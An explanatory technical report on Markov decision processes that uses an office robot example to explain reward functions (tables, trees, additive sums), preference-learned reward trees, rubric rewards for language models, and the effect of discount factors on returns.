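# Rewards, discount factors and value functions in structured planning

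## The office robot and the parts of a planning problem

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A classical planner takes a description of the present situation, a list of actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Decision-theoretic planning covers cases in which actions sometimes fail and there may be no single goal. The planner scores situations, assigns probabilities to each action's possible outcomes, and looks for the course of action with the highest expected score. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The designer tells the agent what to aim at through the reward function, which gives a number to each state, and the discount factor, which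 sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the model to Richard Bellman's 1957 work on multi-stage decisions and Ronald Howard's 1960 work, whose examples included taxi dispatch and when to replace a car. It was used mainly in operations research until AI planning researchers adopted it in the 1990s. It still underlies reinforcement learning, where agents learn from experience which actions lead to reward. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the usual formalism, and *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) applies it to language models that reason step by step.

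### The robot and its 400 states

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a long survey meant to bring MDPs to AI planners, uses one example for most of its points. A robot helps a user in an office. It can fetch the user's coffee, collect and deliver the user's mail, and tidy the user's research lab. Six state features, each a variable describing one aspect of the situation, are enough to specify the state at any moment.

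| Feature | Possible values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's location | mailroom, coffee room, user's office, hallway, lab | 5 |
| Tidiness of the lab | 0 (messiest) to 4 (tidiest) | 5 |
| Mail waiting in the mailbox | yes or no | 2 |
| Robot has mail | yes or no | 2 |
| Coffee request outstanding | yes or no | 2 |
| Robot has coffee | yes or no | 2 |

A *state* assigns one value to each of these features. In one state, the robot is in the hallway, the lab's tidiness is 2, mail is waiting, the robot carries coffee but no mail, and the user wants coffee. Multiplying the number of possible values for each feature gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states.

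Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so adding ten would raise it from 400 to 409,600. AI researchers therefore generally prefer to describe states by their features rather than number them in a list. A *factored MDP* is an MDP whose states, transitions and rewards are all described using features.

### Actions, events and probabilities

On each step the robot takes one *action*. It can move to the next location clockwise or counterclockwise, tidy the lab, pick up mail, get coffee, deliver mail or deliver coffee. Boutilier and colleagues add an eighth action, staying put, in one of their examples.

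Most of these actions work only in the right place. Classical planners usually handle this with preconditions, which forbid an action where it makes no sense. In the office model, the robot can attempt any action anywhere, and the model specifies the result. Trying to pick up mail in the hallway changes nothing. In one version of the example, if the robot tries to deliver coffee outside the user's office, there is a 0.7 chance that a passer-by takes the cup.

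Three things also happen that the robot doesn't cause: mail arrives, the user asks for coffee, and the lab becomes one degree messier. Planners call these exogenous events.

A *transition probability*, written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It covers both what the robot does and what happens around it. Boutilier and colleagues suggest, for example, that a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, and that mail arrives with probability 0.2 on any step when the mailbox is empty. Take those two figures, treat them as independent, and suppose that nothing else can change on this step. A robot that tries to move into the office while the mailbox is empty then faces four possible next states:

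- it reaches the office and no mail comes: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- it reaches the office and mail comes: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- it fails to move and no mail comes: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- it fails to move and mail comes: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The numbers are illustrative and change between examples. Handing over coffee in the office satisfies the user 95% of the time in one example (the coffee spills the rest of the time) and only 30% of the time in another.

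When an action and an event happen in the same step, the result can depend on which comes first. Suppose the robot reaches for the mail during the step in which a letter arrives. If the letter came first, the robot ends the step holding it; otherwise, the letter is still in the box. To define the transition probabilities, the modeller has to decide which order applies or how likely each one is.

### The Markov property

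The "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption about states: once one knows the present state and the action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. In symbols, for the state S at each step t and the action A,

P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …, S₀, A₀) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

When the robot is in the hallway with a cup of coffee, what can happen next depends only on that state, not on how the robot reached it.

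Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Markov property is a property of the model, not of the office. A modeller who finds that the past does matter can often restore the property by adding information to the state. Suppose the user refuses coffee that has gone cold. The feature "robot has coffee" is then too coarse, because the chance of a successful delivery depends on when the robot filled the cup. Replacing its two values with four (no coffee, hot, lukewarm, cold) restores the Markov property but doubles the number of states from 400 to 800.

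A standard MDP also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a real robot might not. It might be able to check for mail only when it is in the mailroom, and even there its sensor might miss mail 8% of the time and report mail that is not there 5% of the time. Partially observable MDPs allow for this uncertainty, but they are far harder to solve. Most of the AI work in the 1990s that adopted MDPs assumed full knowledge of the state.

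### Rewards, costs and the return

The *reward function* gives a number R(s) to each state, and the agent receives that number on each step it spends there. A negative reward works as a penalty. An *action cost* is an amount that the model subtracts when the agent takes a particular action, for example to account for the battery power used in moving. The reward can depend on several features, and a designer can write it compactly as a sum of contributions or as a tree of tests on features.

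In one example, Boutilier and colleagues give the robot 10 points for every step on which no mail is in the mailbox or in the robot's hands. All other states earn 0. The robot starts in the mailroom with the mailbox empty and earns 10. It stays put, and mail arrives. It then picks up the mail, makes two moves to the office and hands the mail over, which earns 10 again. The total for the six states is 20. If the robot loses 1 point for every action except staying put, its four other actions reduce the total to 16.

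The reward in this example depends on the state, not on the action. The robot earned its first 10 points without delivering anything, and after the delivery it would keep earning 10 points per step until the next letter arrived. Delivering mail increases the robot's reward only because it restores the rewarded state.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards, minus any action costs, along one course of events. The sum is usually discounted, with a discount factor γ that makes each reward count for less the later it comes. The totals of 20 and 16 are undiscounted.

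The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the return runs. It may be finite, say 50 steps, or infinite, when the job has no planned end. Some problems fall between the two because they end when the agent reaches a goal, on a step that isn't known in advance. With an infinite horizon, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so very different ways of behaving may all have an infinite total. The most common remedy is discounting, and another is to compare the average reward per step.

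### Policies and values

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, so it still applies when a move fails or a letter arrives. A plan in the everyday sense, a list of things to do in order, goes wrong in those cases. Because of the Markov property, the action needs to depend only on the current state.

With a finite horizon, a policy may need to depend on how many steps remain. For example, a robot with one step left has no reason to fetch coffee that it cannot deliver. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the number of steps remaining never changes, and Howard showed that some optimal policy depends only on the state.

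Boutilier and colleagues give an example policy in which the robot delivers coffee when it is in the office with coffee in hand and moves counterclockwise otherwise. This policy assigns an action to each of the 400 states, which is all the definition requires, but it is a poor one because the action is never to get coffee. With eight actions and 400 states, there are 8⁴⁰⁰ possible policies of this kind. That number has 362 digits, so there are too many policies to try one by one.

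The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward, which is the average return over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. Boutilier and colleagues also use "value" for the score of a single course of events, which reinforcement learning researchers now call the return. The *value function* gives the value of every state, either under a stated policy or under the best one.

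Two states can have the same reward but very different values. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the user is waiting for coffee. While the user waits, a robot in the office with a full cup and a robot in the lab with nothing get the same bad reward, but the first robot's state has a much higher value because one action would end the penalty. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls.

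### A job that does not end

In classical planning, any plan that reaches the goal succeeds, though shorter ones may be preferred. What happens afterwards is not part of the problem. An MDP can express the same kind of task if the designer gives a reward for reaching the goal and makes the goal a state that the agent never leaves and where it earns no further reward.

The office job does not fit that pattern, because its natural goal would be a state with a tidy lab, no outstanding mail and no open coffee request, and such a state does not last. Suppose that on each step mail arrives with probability 0.2 and, independently, the user asks for coffee with probability 0.2. The chance that neither happens is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on a given step and 0.64⁵, or about 0.11, over five steps, even if the lab stays tidy.

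A planner that stops at the goal also cannot tell which of two successful endings is better. One plan may leave the robot in the lab and another in the coffee room, and both succeed if everything is done. Boutilier and colleagues argue that the difference matters. If coffee requests are very likely at any moment and unmet requests carry a heavy penalty, the robot should wait in the coffee room so that it can meet the next request quickly. The goal doesn't require this, but a planner that counts rewards over the steps still to come would choose it, which makes the action of staying put useful.

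Suppose the coffee room is two moves from the office, every action succeeds, and each step with an open request costs 3 points. When a request comes, a robot in the coffee room needs four actions to get the coffee, move twice and deliver it. A robot waiting in the office without coffee needs six, because it must first walk to the coffee room. Waiting in the coffee room therefore saves two steps, or 6 points, per request.

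If the features and actions are taken literally, however, the robot does better to fill a cup before anyone asks and wait with it in the office than to wait in the coffee room. It then needs only one action when the request comes. Coffee in this model never goes cold, and there is no penalty for holding a cup. The advice to wait in the coffee room is an informal judgement, not the output of a planner, and it seems to rest on common sense about coffee that the six features leave out. If the state included the age of the cup and the user refused cold coffee, the coffee room could become the better choice again.

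*Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a later paper on household robots, makes the idea of getting ready more precise. In what it calls "preparation", a robot with no current task looks for the state of its surroundings that minimizes the expected cost of future tasks. This formula leaves out the effort of preparing. An MDP with action costs would include it, so the best policy might be to leave things as they are when requests are rare.

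*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) measures the effect of planning one task at a time. Simulated robots received long sequences of tasks, one by one, and each task began with the surroundings as the last one had left them. A planner that treated each task as the whole problem might clear a table by putting a dirty bowl on the nearest counter, where it got in the way of later work. A planner that also included the expected cost of the next task for every robot reduced the total cost by 10.4% in a home with two robots and by 20.5% in a restaurant with three.

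Part of that gain came from taking the other robots into account, which doesn't apply in an office with only one robot. Talukder and colleagues also ran a planner in which each robot looked ahead only to its own tasks, and their full method beat it by 4.5% and 6.7%. Together, the figures imply that a robot's looking ahead to its own tasks saved roughly 6% in the home and 15% in the restaurant.

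## Writing the reward as a table, a tree or a sum

The office robot's reward function has to put coffee, mail and tidiness on one scale. Boutilier and colleagues suggest a penalty for each. A state loses 3 points if the user has an open coffee request and 2 points if any mail is undelivered, whether it is still in the mailbox or already in the robot's hands. A lab of tidiness i adds i − 4 points, which is 0 for the tidiest lab and −4 for the messiest. As a formula,

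R(s) = −3c − 2m + (i − 4),

where c is 1 if a coffee request is open and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if mail is undelivered and 0 otherwise. The best states get 0 and the worst get −9. If the user wants coffee, mail is waiting and the lab's tidiness is 2, the reward is −3 − 2 − 2 = −7.

### The same reward in different sizes

The most direct way to store this reward is a table with one entry for each of the 400 states. Most of the entries are repeats, because neither the robot's location nor the cup in its hand affects the reward. Those two features have 5 × 2 = 10 combinations, so the table stores the same reward ten times for each setting of the other features.

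Decision analysts use an influence diagram to lay out a problem as a graph, with boxes for decisions and a diamond, called the *value node*, for the reward. Arrows run into the value node only from the features that affect the reward, which here are mail waiting, robot has mail, coffee request and tidiness. The node has a table that gives a reward for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations of their values.

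A reward tree can be smaller because it doesn't have to test every feature on every path. Suppose the tree tests the mailbox first. If mail is waiting there, some mail is undelivered whether or not the robot is carrying more. The tree needs to test what the robot is carrying only if the mailbox is empty. The mail tests therefore have three outcomes. Each is followed by two outcomes for coffee and five for tidiness, so the tree has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 leaves.

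The sum needs only 9 numbers: two for coffee (−3 and 0), two for mail (−2 and 0) and five for tidiness. It also grows more slowly than a full table as features are added. If the designer adds a yes-or-no feature for whether the plants need water, with its own penalty, the sum grows from 9 numbers to 11, while the table grows from 20 to 40.

| Form of the reward | Numbers to store | With the plants added |
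|---|---|---|
| Table of all states | 400 | 800 |
| Table behind the value node | 40 | 80 |
| Tree | 30 | 60 |
| Sum | 9 | 11 |

A state has the same reward in each of these forms, so they all lead to the same best plan. They differ in how easily a person can write, check and change them. Raising the coffee penalty from 3 to 4 means changing one number in the sum, 15 leaves in the tree or 200 entries in the full table.

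### The survey's two tidiness penalties

The survey's text and its drawing of part of the reward tree disagree about the penalty for untidiness. The text gives it as i − 4, but the leaves in the drawing fit (i − 4)/2, or half a point per degree of tidiness. With mail undelivered and a coffee request open, the leaves run from −7 to −5 as the lab gets tidier. With only the mail undelivered, they run from −4 to −2. The rule in the text would give −9 to −5 and −6 to −2.

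Halving the weight changes which problems are worse than others:

| The only thing wrong | Reward with i − 4 | Reward with (i − 4)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee request open | −3 | −3 |
| Mail undelivered | −2 | −2 |
| Tidiness 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Tidiness 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Tidiness 0 | −4 | −2 |

Under the rule in the text, the messiest lab is worse than a user waiting for coffee. Under the rule in the drawing, the messiest lab is only as bad as undelivered mail, which is less bad than a user waiting for coffee. Both rules keep the trade-off between coffee and mail at 3 to 2. This report uses i − 4 as the penalty from here on.

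### What a sum assumes

Adding separate penalties assumes that each feature's effect on the reward doesn't depend on the other features. In the sum above, undelivered mail subtracts 2 points whether or not the user has had coffee. Multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis for outcomes that are good in some respects and bad in others, has an exact condition for when adding is justified. Peter Fishburn worked it out in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it standard in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

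A utility function can be written as a sum of one-feature terms exactly when a person's preferences satisfy *additive independence*. This condition holds if the person's preference between two lotteries (gambles over outcomes with known probabilities) depends only on the probabilities of each feature's values taken separately, and not on which values occur together.

To test it on the robot's user, keep the lab at tidiness 4 and offer two lotteries over how a single step turns out:

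- Lottery A gives a 50% chance that the coffee has come and the mail is delivered, and a 50% chance that neither has happened.
- Lottery B gives a 50% chance that only the coffee has come, and a 50% chance that only the mail is delivered.

Both lotteries give a 50% chance of coffee and a 50% chance of delivered mail. A user whose preferences satisfy additive independence must therefore be indifferent between them. The sum gives both the same expected value, with ½ × 0 + ½ × (−5) = −2.5 for A and ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−3) = −2.5 for B.

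Many people would not be indifferent. Someone who wants to be sure that at least one job gets done will choose B. Another user might never open letters before having coffee, so mail matters only once the coffee has come. The reward is −3 while the coffee request is open, with or without mail. Once the coffee has come, it is −2 if mail is undelivered and 0 if it isn't. Lottery A is now worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−3) = −1.5, and B is still worth −2.5, so this user prefers A.

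No choice of weights lets a sum reproduce this preference. While the coffee request is open, delivering the mail doesn't change the reward, so the mail term would need the same value whether or not the mail has been delivered. Once the coffee arrives, those two values would need to differ by 2.

A tree can easily represent this reward. It first tests whether a coffee request is open. If one is, the tree ends in a leaf worth −3. Otherwise it tests for undelivered mail and ends in −2 if there is any and 0 if there is none. If checking for undelivered mail takes a single test, the tree has three leaves.

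### Sums over groups of features

When tidiness is included again, each of the tree's three leaves has to split into five, which makes 15. If a messy lab is equally bad before and after coffee, the tree is again wasteful, because the reward can be written as a sum of two parts, one for coffee and mail together and one for tidiness. The first part needs four numbers, one for each combination of coffee and mail, and the second needs five, so the total is 9.

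Fahiem Bacchus and Adam Grove gave the general version in 1995 under the name *generalised additive independence*. The designer chooses groups of features, and a feature may belong to more than one group. The condition is that preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities within each group. If it holds, the utility is a sum with one term per group:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ),

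where xⱼ stands for the values of the features in group j. Ordinary additive independence is the special case in which every group contains one feature.

Groups overlap when one feature interacts with several others. If the user also minds the mess twice as much while waiting for coffee, coffee belongs to one group with mail and to another with tidiness. The saving is small with three features but grows quickly as features are added. If ten yes-or-no features each interacted with the coffee request but not with one another, a full table would need 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries, while ten groups of two features would need 40.

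The lottery test still works if the two lotteries give the same probabilities to each group of variables taken together. Lotteries A and B are no longer a fair test for the user who ignores mail before coffee, because they give different probabilities to coffee and mail together.

Researchers working on factored MDPs commonly write rewards in this form. In *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs*, Kveton and Hauskrecht (2012) define the reward as a sum of local functions, each depending on the action and a small subset of the features. They tested their planning method on a problem with more than 2¹⁰⁰ states, too many to list in a table. They also warn that a compact description of the problem doesn't guarantee a compact solution. Whether the values can be grouped as neatly as the rewards, for instance in a value tree, also depends on what the actions do.

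### Checklists for language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to choose how to write the reward, and they often score an answer with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. In the standard method, as described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, less any penalties, divided by the total positive weight, and it cannot go below 0 or above 1.

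Such a sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a rubric gives weight 3 to correct medical facts and weight 2 each to a friendly tone and a clear layout. An answer with wrong facts but a friendly tone and clear layout scores 4/7, or 0.57. A correct answer that is curt and untidy scores 3/7, or 0.43, so training rewards the wrong answer more.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a gate that sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. With the facts marked as essential, the two answers above would score 0 and 0.43. As with the user who ignores mail before coffee, a test at the top decides whether the rest counts. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) is more flexible, and adjusts the score for each criterion using a graph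 of which criteria depend on which others.

It isn't clear how much the method of combining scores matters in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. Neither a hierarchy nor a different weighting scheme consistently improved accuracy over a flat weighted sum, and with one judge the flat sum did best. But the experiment measured how well rubrics evaluate answers. Training can push a model toward answers that satisfy the easy criteria and skip the hard one, so a flaw that rarely matters in evaluation could matter more in training.

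### Learning a reward tree from comparisons

A user may have no idea whether an open coffee request is worth 3 points or 5, but can usually tell which of two recordings of the robot looks better. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, turned such comparisons into reward trees. Their algorithm goes through these steps repeatedly:

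1. A person watches two runs of the same length and states how likely it is that one is better than the other.
2. The algorithm looks for a score for each run, so that the differences between scores match those judgements as closely as possible. It uses a bell-curve model in which 84% confidence corresponds to a difference of about 1.
3. It divides each run's score evenly among the run's steps. The reward at a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into that leaf.
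4. It grows the tree by adding whichever test makes the step scores within the leaves most alike, as in an ordinary regression tree, up to a size limit.
5. It removes tests one by one and keeps the tree that best balances a good fit to the comparisons against a small number of leaves.
6. It chooses new pairs for the person to compare, favouring runs that might turn out to be very good given how uncertain the leaf rewards still are.

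An agent then learns to maximise the reward from the tree, either afterwards or while the comparisons are still coming in.

Dividing the score evenly can credit the wrong feature. Suppose the office robot makes two runs of 10 steps, and the comparisons give them scores of 10 and 0, or 1 and 0 per step. In the better run no coffee request is open on 8 of the steps, and in the worse run on 2. A test for the coffee request would produce leaves worth 0.8 and 0.2. If the robot also happened to spend 9 steps of the better run in the hallway and 1 step of the worse run there, a test for the hallway would produce leaves worth 0.9 and 0.1. The squared errors add up to 1.8 for the hallway test and 3.2 for the coffee test, so the algorithm picks the hallway test and the resulting tree rewards the robot for being in the hallway.

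This mistake, known as causal confusion, happened in the experiments. Bewley and Lecue tried four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a car to a goal, and getting through a maze with lava to reach food. Each task used at most a little over 600 comparisons, or about an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the task's original reward, the agents did as well as an agent trained directly on that reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the other two.

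With comparisons from 62 people, the pendulum and landing tasks still went well, but the car and maze tasks did not. The car always started facing right, and most of the recorded runs that reached the goal had driven straight ahead. The tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, in some places, rewarded facing away from the goal. The researchers could find the faulty tests by reading the tree.

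The timing of the comparisons also affects the result. In one landing experiment, a single person compared runs while the agent was learning, and the tree stopped changing after 100 runs. It rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent learned to crash. In a second attempt, the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalised descending too fast, and the agent learned to land softly.

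### How learned trees compare with neural networks

Most researchers who learn rewards from comparisons use neural networks, which are more flexible than trees but hard to read. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on simulated jets that had to follow another aircraft, chase one that turned erratically, or approach a runway. A program compared the runs using a hidden reward, and each method got 1,000 comparisons over 200 runs. The researchers also tried a new rule for growing the tree, which picks the test that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.

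They scored each learned reward by how well an agent did when planning with it. A score of 0 means that the agent did as well as one using the hidden reward, and 1 means that it did no better than random. These are the medians over ten repeats:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new rule | Tree, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

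The negative score means that agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the hidden one, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. The trees came close to the networks except in the following task.

All three hidden rewards were sums of one-feature terms. These ought to be awkward for trees, since each extra term multiplies the number of leaves a tree needs but adds only one term to a sum. This can't fully explain the gap, because it was smallest for the landing reward, which had the most terms. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up as a reward becomes less linear, but say this needs more experiments. A tree can match a sudden jump in the reward with one test, but it needs many to approximate a slope.

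*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, examines one tree with 17 leaves from the chase task. The hidden reward included a penalty of 100 for flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had a threshold at exactly that altitude. The hidden reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the tree had no test for any distance below 43.3. Even so, an agent using this tree did slightly better than one using the hidden reward.

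In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) replaced the hard tests with soft ones. Each test sends a state left or right with some probability, and the reward is the average over the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each. All the tests and leaves can then be trained together, as in a neural network. Using only the most likely leaf gives a reward that people can read.

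In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while staying on a stretch of track. The true reward was 1 per step if the pole was nearly upright and the cart was within bounds. In the training runs, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart got out of bounds, so the comparisons contained little information about the cart's position, and the learned tree depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. An agent trained on the tree's most likely leaf scored a perfect 200 from normal starting positions but only 7.7 from the edge of the allowed track, where an agent trained on the true reward scored 172.0. A neural network reward had the same flaw, and an agent trained on it scored 20.7 from the edge, but with the tree one could see the flaw before training any agent.

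The advantage shrank on harder problems. Kalra and Brown tested the rewards on two Atari video games and compared the averages of the middle half of results. The best tree scored 29.3 in Breakout, against 48.9 for a neural network reward, and 94.9 in Beam Rider, against 254.9. Both tree scores came from using the weighted average over all the leaves as the reward, which cannot be traced to a few tests.

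Later work has applied trees to preferences over single items. Li (2025) used a neural network to rate answers from language models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A tree at most three tests deep then used the differences between two answers' ratings to predict which answer people would prefer. In January 2025 this method led RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with a score of 95.4, against 94.3 for the model it started from. Because the tree works on differences, it compares two answers but doesn't give either one a reward.

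*DT-PBO* (2025) criticises learning from differences because a reader can't easily see which item is best overall. Its method builds a shallow tree on the features themselves, using tests that put as many winners as possible on one side and losers on the other. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a small example with options at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale. The person likes 0.4 best and 0.8 least. A test at 0.6 separates the winner from the loser in two of the three comparisons, and a test at 0.3 settles the third, so the tree puts the best region between 0.3 and 0.6. Both methods look for the option a person likes most and don't train an agent to act over many steps, so they don't have to divide a run's score among its steps.

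## What a discount factor of 0.9 does to a stream of rewards

However the designer writes the reward, the discount factor γ sets how much each step's reward counts toward the return. The present step's reward counts in full, the next step's counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times, and so on. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A discount factor of γ = 0.9 multiplies the first five rewards by 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that a robot would then have no reason to move if it had to move before earning any reward.

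### The geometric sum

Suppose the robot earns 1 point on every step for ever, and call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term. So S − γS = 1, and

S = 1/(1 − γ).

An endless stream of one point per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A stream of w points per step is worth w times as much. The office reward ranges from −9 to 0 per step, so the value of every state lies between −90 and 0 at γ = 0.9.

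A reward n steps away has weight γⁿ, so its weight halves every ln ½ / ln γ steps, or about every 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9. The steps after the first n carry a share γⁿ of the total weight, so the first n carry 1 − γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 steps carry about 90% of the total.

| γ | Worth of 1 point per step for ever | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Steps that carry 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
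| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,301 |

Discounting shrinks the weight of future rewards gradually, with no cutoff. Engineers often call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. By this rule of thumb, which *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. However, the first 100 steps carry only 63% of the total weight, and a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size.

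### Steps and minutes

The discount factor applies once per step, however long a step lasts. With a factor of 0.9, a reward's weight halves every 6.6 minutes if a step lasts a minute, and every 66 seconds if it lasts ten seconds. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the discount factor as part of the objective, distinct from the physical sampling interval. A designer who changes the step length but wants the same objective therefore has to change γ as well.

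If γ = 0.9 for a one-minute step, discounting at the same rate requires γ = 0.9² = 0.81 for a two-minute step and √0.9, or about 0.949, for a half-minute step. In general, a step of length h needs γ = e^(−λh), where λ is a fixed rate, here about 0.105 per minute. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on robotic manipulation, derives this form from the assumption that a given extra delay always reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction, however long the agent has already waited.

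When steps lengthen from one minute to two, the reward per step has to change along with γ. One point per minute forever is worth 10. With two-minute steps, the robot should earn 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 per step, which keeps the value at 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10. If the designer changes γ to 0.81 but leaves the reward at 1 per step, the value drops to 5.26. If the designer changes neither, the value stays at 10, but a reward's weight halves with every 13 minutes of delay.

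The detonation-engine controllers in *Timescale Separation* had this problem because they made decisions at different intervals in different experiments. *Timescale Separation* set γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the interval and T is a fixed window of time. In one setup, this trained better controllers than a fixed γ did. The formula only approximates the exponential rule. With a ten-minute window, it gives 0.9 for one-minute steps and 0.8 for two-minute steps, while the exponential rule would give 0.81 for two-minute steps.

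Steps can also differ in length within a single task. The agent in *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) chooses how long to plan while its surroundings keep changing, and a decision that takes k frames is discounted by γᵏ. If every decision were discounted by 0.9 regardless of its length, a goal ten frames away would keep 90% of its value if the agent reached it in one long decision and 35% if it took ten short ones, although both take the same time.

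### The mail run at 0.9

Boutilier and colleagues apply a factor of 0.9 to the mail run that earned 20 points, or 16 after action costs.

| Step | State and action | Reward less cost | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mailroom, no mail; stays put | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | Mailroom, mail waiting; picks it up | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | Mailroom, carrying mail; moves | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
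| 3 | Hallway, carrying mail; moves | −1 | 0.729 | −0.729 |
| 4 | Office, carrying mail; delivers it | −1 | 0.656 | −0.656 |
| 5 | Office, no mail | 10 | 0.590 | 5.905 |

The discounted contributions add up to 12.8. The survey gives 12.2 because it also subtracts a penalty for an action in the last state. Its undiscounted total of 16 doesn't include that penalty.

The survey then gives an upper bound of 66 on the total discounted reward. In the best case, no more letters arrive and the robot earns 10 on every later step. Those steps are worth 10 × 0.9⁶/(1 − 0.9) = 53.1, which brings the total to 65.4. With four action costs instead of five, the total is 65.95, so the bound holds either way.

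If the mailbox had stayed empty from the start, the robot would have earned a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The letter reduced that total by 34 points, 31 from the four steps without a reward and 3 from the actions. The same letter 22 steps later would have reduced it by only 3.4.

### Events and lasting conditions

About four-fifths of the 65.4 comes from the steps after the run, and that part depends on no more letters arriving. If mail arrives with probability 0.2 per step, as elsewhere in the survey, the good condition will not last long.

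Take a feature that adds w points per step while it is true. It becomes true after k steps, and from then on the robot has a chance p of losing it on each step. If it never comes back, the chance that it is still true j steps later is (1 − p)ʲ, and a reward on that step has weight γᵏ⁺ʲ. The expected worth of the feature is therefore

wγᵏ × [1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + …] = wγᵏ / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

This is the geometric sum again, with γ(1 − p) in place of γ. A risk of losing the feature works like a second discount factor. For a feature that adds 1 point per step and becomes true after one step, the formula gives:

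| Chance of loss per step | Worth at γ = 0.9 | Worth at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lasts for ever) | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 9.08 |
| 0.2 | 3.21 | 4.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| 1 (lasts one step) | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The last row is a reward for an event, such as 1 point at the moment of delivery. The first row is a reward for a condition that never ends. At γ = 0.9 the condition is worth ten times as much as the event, although the designer wrote "1 point" for both. If a new letter arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, a designer would have to give 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 35.7 points at delivery to match the survey's 10 points per step without mail.

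Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the permanent condition eleven times as valuable but adds only 10% to the event's value. Changing the discount factor therefore changes how much of one thing the robot should give up to get another, which can change the best plan.

Tidying the lab falls between the two extremes. Each degree of tidiness is worth 1 point per step under the penalty i − 4. Suppose the lab starts at its messiest and, once tidied, gets one degree messier with probability 0.1 per step until it is back at its messiest. A robot already in the lab gains 4.74 points by tidying one degree, about half of what it would gain if the lab never got messier again.

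If the robot starts two moves away and loses 1 point per action, the two moves and the tidying reduce its return by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The extra degree of tidiness now comes after three steps and is worth 0.729/0.19 = 3.84, so the trip is worthwhile. If the lab gets messier with probability 0.5 per step, the degree is worth only 1.33, and a robot that would tidy just one degree does better to stay away. This follows from the reward, the discount factor and how fast people make a mess, though a user might mistake it for a fault in the planner.

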